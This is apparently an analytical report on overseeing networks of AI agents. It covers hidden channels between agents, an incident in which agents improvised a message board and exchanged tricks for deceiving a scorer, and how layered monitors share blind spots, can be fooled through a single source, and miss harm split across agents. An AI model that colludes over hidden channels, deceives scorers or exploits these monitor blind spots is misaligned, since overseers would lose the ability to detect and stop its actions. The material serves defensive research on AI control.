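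A reply doesn't prove influence, and it was unclear how much of the activity on Moltbook was directed by people. If one person tells two agents to promote the same product, the agents may never reply to each other. The public network then contains no link between them, although their behaviour has a common source. A person can also stage a long exchange between two agents that would otherwise ignore each other. Counts of public replies can therefore miss some connections and exaggerate others, even when every message is available.

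### Inferring links from logs

An operator who suspects hidden links can look for messages that one agent wrote and another read. How well this works depends on how complete the logs are. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched their transcripts for each message's author. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author, and found no author for one.

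Their earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The first attempt to measure the set's completeness traced three of 15 messages about the attack to their authors, while a more thorough search by OpenAI traced six. Incomplete logs are especially harmful when an operator needs to see both ends of a link. If logs capture 30% of what agents send and, independently, 30% of what they read, both ends appear in only 9% of cases. With 90% of each, both appear in 81%.

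An operator can also infer too many links from logs. An unread message doesn't link agents, so the investigators matched messages with agents that had read and reacted to them. The resulting collection contained about 110,000 messages, many more than they had identified on the board itself. They think much of the excess came from agents' failed attempts to post. An operator who counted all of these messages as links would overestimate how much the agents communicated.

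Timing helps show who influenced whom, but only if the times are accurate enough. Most actions in the transcripts had no recorded time, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent had looked up the time. In a test on actions with known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. If W1 and Y state the same new idea ten seconds apart, investigators can't tell from estimates like these which of them had it first.

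### Inferring links from correlated behaviour

When agents communicate over an unlogged channel, the operator can still look for agents whose behaviour changes together. If W1 and Y both raise their price estimates whenever either learns of a shortage, they may be in contact. But as with sudden agreement within a group, a shared source or model could also explain the pattern.

The July incident includes examples of both errors. The founder of the main board thought many other agents had discovered messaging at the same time, although its own first message had inspired at least some of them. The first two mailboxes look like a case of copying, but the investigators believe the second agent had the idea independently.

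False alarms become a serious problem as the number of agents grows, because the operator has to test every pair. The nine-agent network has 27 pairs without a declared link. If a test wrongly reports a link for 1% of unconnected pairs, and its errors are independent, there is a 24% chance of at least one false link. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the same test would report about 7,200 false links. A stricter test would report fewer false links but miss more real ones.

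An experiment can separate influence from a common cause. The operator could give W1 some harmless made-up information, such as a new code name for an order, on ten days chosen at random from 20. Suppose Y uses the code name on exactly those ten days. If Y had picked ten days at random, the chance of a perfect match would be one in 184,756. News that both agents read can't explain the match either, because it doesn't depend on the operator's random choice.

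This experiment tests only whether information travels from W1 to Y. Nine such experiments, one for each agent, would cover all 72 directions in the network, but without the supplier's help, the company can't plant information with the supplier's agents or observe what they do internally. The agents might also pass on only some kinds of information. Two agents that exchange tricks for deceiving a scorer may have no reason to mention an order's code name.

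### What changed in practice

After the incident, OpenAI removed the shared service from the affected research environment and began restricting its research systems' network access. It also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and it aims to cover every agent that has tools. The monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If the first message on the main board had triggered this procedure, a pause an hour later would have stopped the agents well before 53 of them were posting.

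OpenAI also plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents, or between separate runs, as a reason to escalate an alert. An unexpected link would then count as a warning even if no message on it looked harmful. The company also intends to train agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels. As of August, it was still working on parts of this programme, including the escalation rules and the tools for stopping a whole category of tests at once. These measures may detect or prevent hidden links, but they don't give an operator a full map of the actual network.

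### How often the two networks differ

One incident proves that the declared and actual networks can differ completely, but it doesn't show how often they differ. Tens of thousands of agents ran in July, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them. The conditions were also unusual, since many tasks were impossible, some agents could work for days, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products.

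There is some evidence from other runs. OpenAI reports rare cases of agents using improvised channels while it was training some of its models. In one training run it examined closely, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that the agents should have kept separate, rose sharply. OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create improvised boards since at least May. All of this comes from one company, and mostly from models in training or under test.

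Investigations after incidents can't show how common hidden links between agents are, because they begin with cases where something went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants such investigations to establish, including whether different copies of a model colluded. The answers would help explain individual failures, but to estimate how often hidden links occur, researchers would need a random sample of ordinary runs from several companies, with complete logs from every service the agents share.

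For each run, they could then report the share of actual links that were declared and the share of declared links that the agents used. Suppose the agents in the nine-agent network use seven of their nine declared links, as well as the hidden one between W1 and Y. The first figure would be seven out of eight, and the second seven out of nine. The first shows how much a map based on the configuration would miss, and the second shows how many checks might be placed on unused links.

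Researchers would also have to measure how many hidden links their method misses, for example by planting some. If they add one hidden link to each of 50 runs and the method finds 40 of them, it misses 20%. If it then found hidden links in 4% of ordinary runs, that would suggest about 5% actually have them, ignoring false alarms. If it found none in 300 randomly chosen runs, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.3% of such runs contain one.

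The sample should include different kinds of work, with results reported separately for each. Agents in July looked for help mainly when they couldn't solve their tasks, and they joined the board more often when they had larger reasoning budgets. A low rate among customer service agents that finish within minutes would therefore be weak evidence about the rate among research agents that work for days on problems that may have no solution.

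## Do more checks catch more?

An operator who can't map the actual network might check every message, perhaps several times. That only makes sense if the extra checks do more good than harm and one check catches what another misses. *MESA*'s results already cast some doubt on this, since checking every channel stopped barely more attacks than checking the top fifth and lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks.

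### How false alarms add up

Suppose a check stops 1% of harmless messages and a task takes 40 messages. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%.

If the operator checks only eight of the messages, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task falls to 8%. Over 1,000 harmless tasks, there are about 80 false alarms instead of 400. An agent that can try another approach after an alarm loses little, but if every alarm ends the task, checking every message makes a third of harmless tasks fail.

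Adding checks to the same message also adds false alarms if any one of them can block it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured this for seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The strictest safeguard alone refused 39% of harmless requests. If the seven had made independent errors, at least one would have refused 81%. Many of their errors coincided, which lowered the figure to 60%. But when combined into one system, the safeguards refused 83%, because they also affected one another.

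### Shared blind spots

Errors that coincide keep false alarms down, but they make extra checks less useful against real dangers. Three independent checks that each miss 20% of dangerous messages jointly miss 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. All three then miss the same 10% of dangerous messages. Each misses one in nine of the rest, so together they miss

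0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%.

The second check lowers the miss rate from 20% to 11.1%, the third lowers it by only one more percentage point, and no number of further checks brings it below 10%.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) puts this in a general form. Let a be the chance that a check accepts a particular wrong answer, which varies from one answer to another. All k checks accept that answer with probability aᵏ, so their joint miss rate is the average of aᵏ over all wrong answers. If 90% of an agent's answers are right and the checks never reject a right one, the share of right answers among those that pass is

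0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × average of aᵏ).

With three independent checks that each miss 20%, this figure is 99.9%. With the shared blind spot, it is 98.9% no matter how many checks the operator adds.

Monitors can share blind spots for several reasons. Those built on the same model share its errors, and different models may have learned from similar data. Monitors can also share a prompt. If they are all prompted to look for large payments and deleted files, but not changed bank details, they may all overlook those changes. Monitors that read the same evidence can all be misled by the same forged document. Even checks with nothing in common tend to fail on the same hard cases.

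### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing the best model from each developer may therefore add less variety than it appears to.

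A monitor usually chooses between only two verdicts, so what matters is whether monitors fail on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. He converted the average correlation between their errors, r, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

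With k = 9 judges and a correlation of r = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 91% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may reflect ambiguous sentences.

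*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap, with ten judges worth 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly in 98.4% of cases, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

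Some pairs of models make the same mistakes much less often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a difficult science question, out of the cases where at least one of them was wrong. The share ranged from 2% to 47% across four pairs. An operator can therefore gain from adding a second model, but has to measure this overlap to choose which one.

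### Checks that work differently

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on agents' actions, using 560 actions that a check should block. Two language models each missed 10.5% of these actions, and 5.2% were missed by both, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Yang also paired the same kind of model with 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text without using a language model. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and 1.3% were missed by both the rules and the model, close to the 1.4% expected. Pairing language models from different companies did not make their errors independent.

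Yang also measured how much each addition helped a group of three language models. Averaged over the four possible groups, adding the rules caught 21.5 more dangerous actions and adding a fourth language model caught 5.5 more, if referring a case to a person doesn't count as catching it. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the group caught no more than before because its language models already caught those actions. So a check's accuracy when used alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to a group.

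Simple rules aren't a general solution. In an area they weren't written for, they missed 53% of dangerous actions. Even if their errors had been fully independent of a language model's, they would have caught only about half of the dangerous actions the model let through. On another research team's collection of risky commands, the rules' errors also overlapped more with the models' errors. None of these tests involved anyone trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knows the rules can avoid triggering them.

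Monitors can also be made less likely to share errors by giving them different sources to read. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) created twelve monitors by having each of four small language models check payments separately against an invoice, a company record and a supplier's website. Every attack that reliably led monitors to approve a fraud came through one source and fooled only the monitors that read that source. A rule requiring approvals based on at least two sources was as safe as the best rule that counted votes, but blocked only 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%.

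In the nine-agent network, if the supplier's agent X asks W5 to pay a new account, three monitors that all read X's message add little protection. A monitor that reads the order and another that reads the bank details on file would be harder to fool together. Zanolini's attackers could still use the agent's explanation of the payment, which every monitor read, to make monitors block correct payments. After one such attack, the only monitors that still approved all read the same source. Adding a program that compares the payment's details with the company record solved the problem for the attacks he measured. The payments were synthetic, and real companies may not have three independent records for each payment.

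### Monitors with and without memory

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, compared four defences on the same tasks. Several agents based on GPT-5.4 worked on different problems in a shared codebase. In some runs one compromised agent tried to insert a security flaw, and in others agents colluded to do so. The defences were:

- a warning in the agents' instructions
- a monitor without memory, which judged each message or tool call alone
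- a "guardian", which also read everything the same agent had written before
- a second model without tools, which summarised outside content before an agent read it

The monitor and the guardian both ran on GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, and blocked anything they rated at least 0.5 on a scale of suspicion from 0 to 1. The table shows results from 50 runs of each kind:

| Defence | Attacks by a compromised agent that succeeded | Attacks by colluding agents that succeeded | Problems solved without an attack |
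|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
| Warning | 64% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Monitor without memory | 12% | 30% | 52.0% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |
| Second model | 48% | 24% | 46.5% |

Memory made no difference against a compromised agent, presumably because a single edit that inserts a flaw looks suspicious on its own. None of the defences measurably reduced collusion. Only the second model clearly lowered task success, because its summaries left out information the agents needed. The other differences in task success could be due to chance.

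The guardian is a weak test of whether memory helps catch collusion, because it kept a separate history for each agent and never compared the histories. The detection instructions listed in the paper describe injected instructions and compromised agents but not collusion, which may also explain part of the failure. The attacks followed fixed templates, so the defences would probably do worse against attackers who adapt.

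The best defence also depends on the threat. When users asked web-browsing agents based on Qwen3-235B to do something harmful, the warning alone reduced successful attacks from 36% to 7%, about as much as the other defences did.

Raising the monitor's threshold reduced false alarms but let more attacks through:

| Threshold | Attacks by a compromised agent that succeeded | Harmless actions blocked in 50 tasks | Problems solved without an attack |
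|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 | 52.0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 | 58.0% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 | 59.5% |

At the lowest threshold, the 27 blocked actions occurred in 14 tasks, or 28% of the total. If they had been spread at random, they would have affected about 42% of tasks. The false alarms were therefore clustered, so the calculation that assumes independent errors overstates how many tasks they interrupt. Agents usually recovered by trying another approach.

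### Harm that no single message contains

Suppose the company in the example requires approval for payments above $5,000, and W1, W2, W3 and W4 each send $4,000 to the same account. A monitor that reads one payment at a time finds nothing wrong, although the total is $16,000. A more capable model reading one payment at a time would do no better, because no single payment shows the total. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) tested several monitors on attacks divided among agents, and detection returned only when the researchers changed what the monitor could observe.

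*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends looking in the orchestrator's record because it contains every request the orchestrator sent. A monitor that reads H's record would find all four payment instructions together, but it would find nothing if the four workers had arranged the payments among themselves through a hidden channel. A payment service that adds up transfers to each account would detect the pattern in either case, but it helps only with payments.

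A monitor that sees more of the interaction has to read more. If a task has 40 messages of equal length, a monitor without memory reads 40 messages, while one that rereads the whole history each time reads 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820, about 20 times as many. If nine agents write 40 messages each and the monitor rereads all of them after every message, it reads about 65,000 instead of 360, or 180 times as many. Storing text the model has already processed reduces the computation, but the history may still outgrow the context window.

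Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, looked for a cheaper method. They built a system that divides a cyberattack among several user accounts, so that each conversation looks like ordinary engineering work. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught these attacks only about 20% of the time. Their own monitor works in three steps:

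1. A cheap monitor rates each request by itself.
2. A program converts the request into a list of numbers and places it in a cluster with similar earlier requests, including those from other accounts.
3. If the request is fairly suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together.

The program compares each new request with the centre of each cluster instead of every earlier request. If there are a million earlier requests in 1,000 clusters, it makes about a thousandth as many comparisons. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than a standard one and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew.

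The method also reduces privacy, because it stores conversations from many users and shows parts of them to the same model. In the nine-agent network, the supplier might refuse to let the company keep its messages. Deleting records after a week would limit the exposure, but if an attacker waited eight days between steps, the record of each step would be gone before the next one, and the method couldn't connect them.

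### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Checks can also work in sequence, with a cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger monitor and then to a person. This arrangement has the opposite effect from letting any check block an action. Suppose that two independent checks each miss 20% of dangerous actions and stop 1% of harmless ones:

| Rule for blocking | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
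| Either check can block | 4% | 2% |
| Both checks must agree | 36% | 0.01% |

When checks run in sequence, the second reviews only the actions that the first flags, so the first has to err on the side of flagging too many. Anthropic designed the two-stage check in Claude Code this way. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, which should make it harder for the agent to persuade the check to approve an action.

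The earlier example of 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, gives a rough idea of how much work would reach a person. Suppose that this is one day's work and that each case takes three minutes to review:

| Cases the person reviews | Cases per day | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 500 |
| Everything the first stage flags | 859 | 43 |
| Everything the second stage still flags | 48 | 2.4 |

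One person could therefore handle the last queue. But only about eight of its 48 cases would be dangerous, and people become less careful as they work through many requests. In Anthropic's test, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, according to Hyrax. A reviewer who knows that one case in six is dangerous would probably pay more attention than someone interrupted while coding. Keeping an action blocked until the reviewer releases it also helps.

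The estimate depends heavily on the kind of work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the check missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 19.8% of the others. At those rates, the person would receive nearly 2,000 false alarms a day, which would take about 99 hours to review. Only two of the ten dangerous actions would reach them.

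Referring cases to a person can also make a monitor look better than it is. One of Yang's language models referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if every referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if none did. If a reviewer stopped half of the referred actions, the miss rate would be 5.6%.

An operator could use the reviewer's spare time to check actions that no monitor flagged. In the example, the reviewer has 5.6 hours left in an eight-hour day, enough to check 112 actions. But fewer than two of the roughly 9,950 unflagged actions are dangerous, so the reviewer would find one about every 50 days. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) also found that random audits help little. Auditing 40% of cases lowered the remaining error rate from 25% to 22%. Four checks that miss different errors lowered it to 14%, but cost more. Random audits are more useful for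 estimating how much the monitors miss.

### Choosing between another check and a better-placed one

To compare the options, an operator can plant known faults and record which checks catch each one. Suppose the company plants 200 faults, of which its present check between H and W5 catches 120. It could add a second language model at the same place, or check the link between W5 and X against the original orders:

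| Option | Faults it catches alone | Faults it catches that the present check misses | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model at H–W5 | 130 | 12 | 1% |
| Order check at W5–X | 70 | 35 | 2% |

The order check catches fewer faults alone than the second model, but it adds nearly three times as many to those the present check catches. To weigh these extra catches against false alarms, the operator also needs to know how common dangerous messages are and what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that ten in 10,000 messages are dangerous, an undetected one costs $2,000 and a false alarm costs $5. Adding the second model would prevent $1,200 of damage and cause $500 of disruption, for a net gain of $700. Adding the order check would prevent $3,500 and cause $1,000, for a net gain of $2,500. The operator would still have to subtract running costs and reviewers' time from both gains.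 If it could afford only one check, it would also have to test the order check without the present one, since moving a check leaves its old position uncovered.

Operators should count the extra false alarms over complete tasks, because an agent may recover from a blocked message or lose something it can't replace. *AgentSoV* found that more observation can also make a diagnosis worse. Operators should plant faults that represent each threat they fear, since ORBIT's monitors did well against one compromised agent but failed against collusion.

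The operator has to run every check on every planted fault, even those another check has already stopped, to learn which faults more than one check misses. Real incidents are a poor substitute for planted faults. When Anthropic compared its automated check with manual approval in actual use, it examined sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, so the comparison left out any harm the pipeline had missed.

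The operator also has to record which model answered. In Yang's study, 50 of one language model's 112 batches went to a different version from the one he had requested, usually with no other sign of the change. The test also needs many faults, because the checks in a good combination rarely all miss the same one. Yang's best pairs jointly missed only about seven of 560 dangerous actions. At that rate, an operator who planted 50 faults would expect fewer than one joint miss and could hardly tell a good combination from an excellent one.
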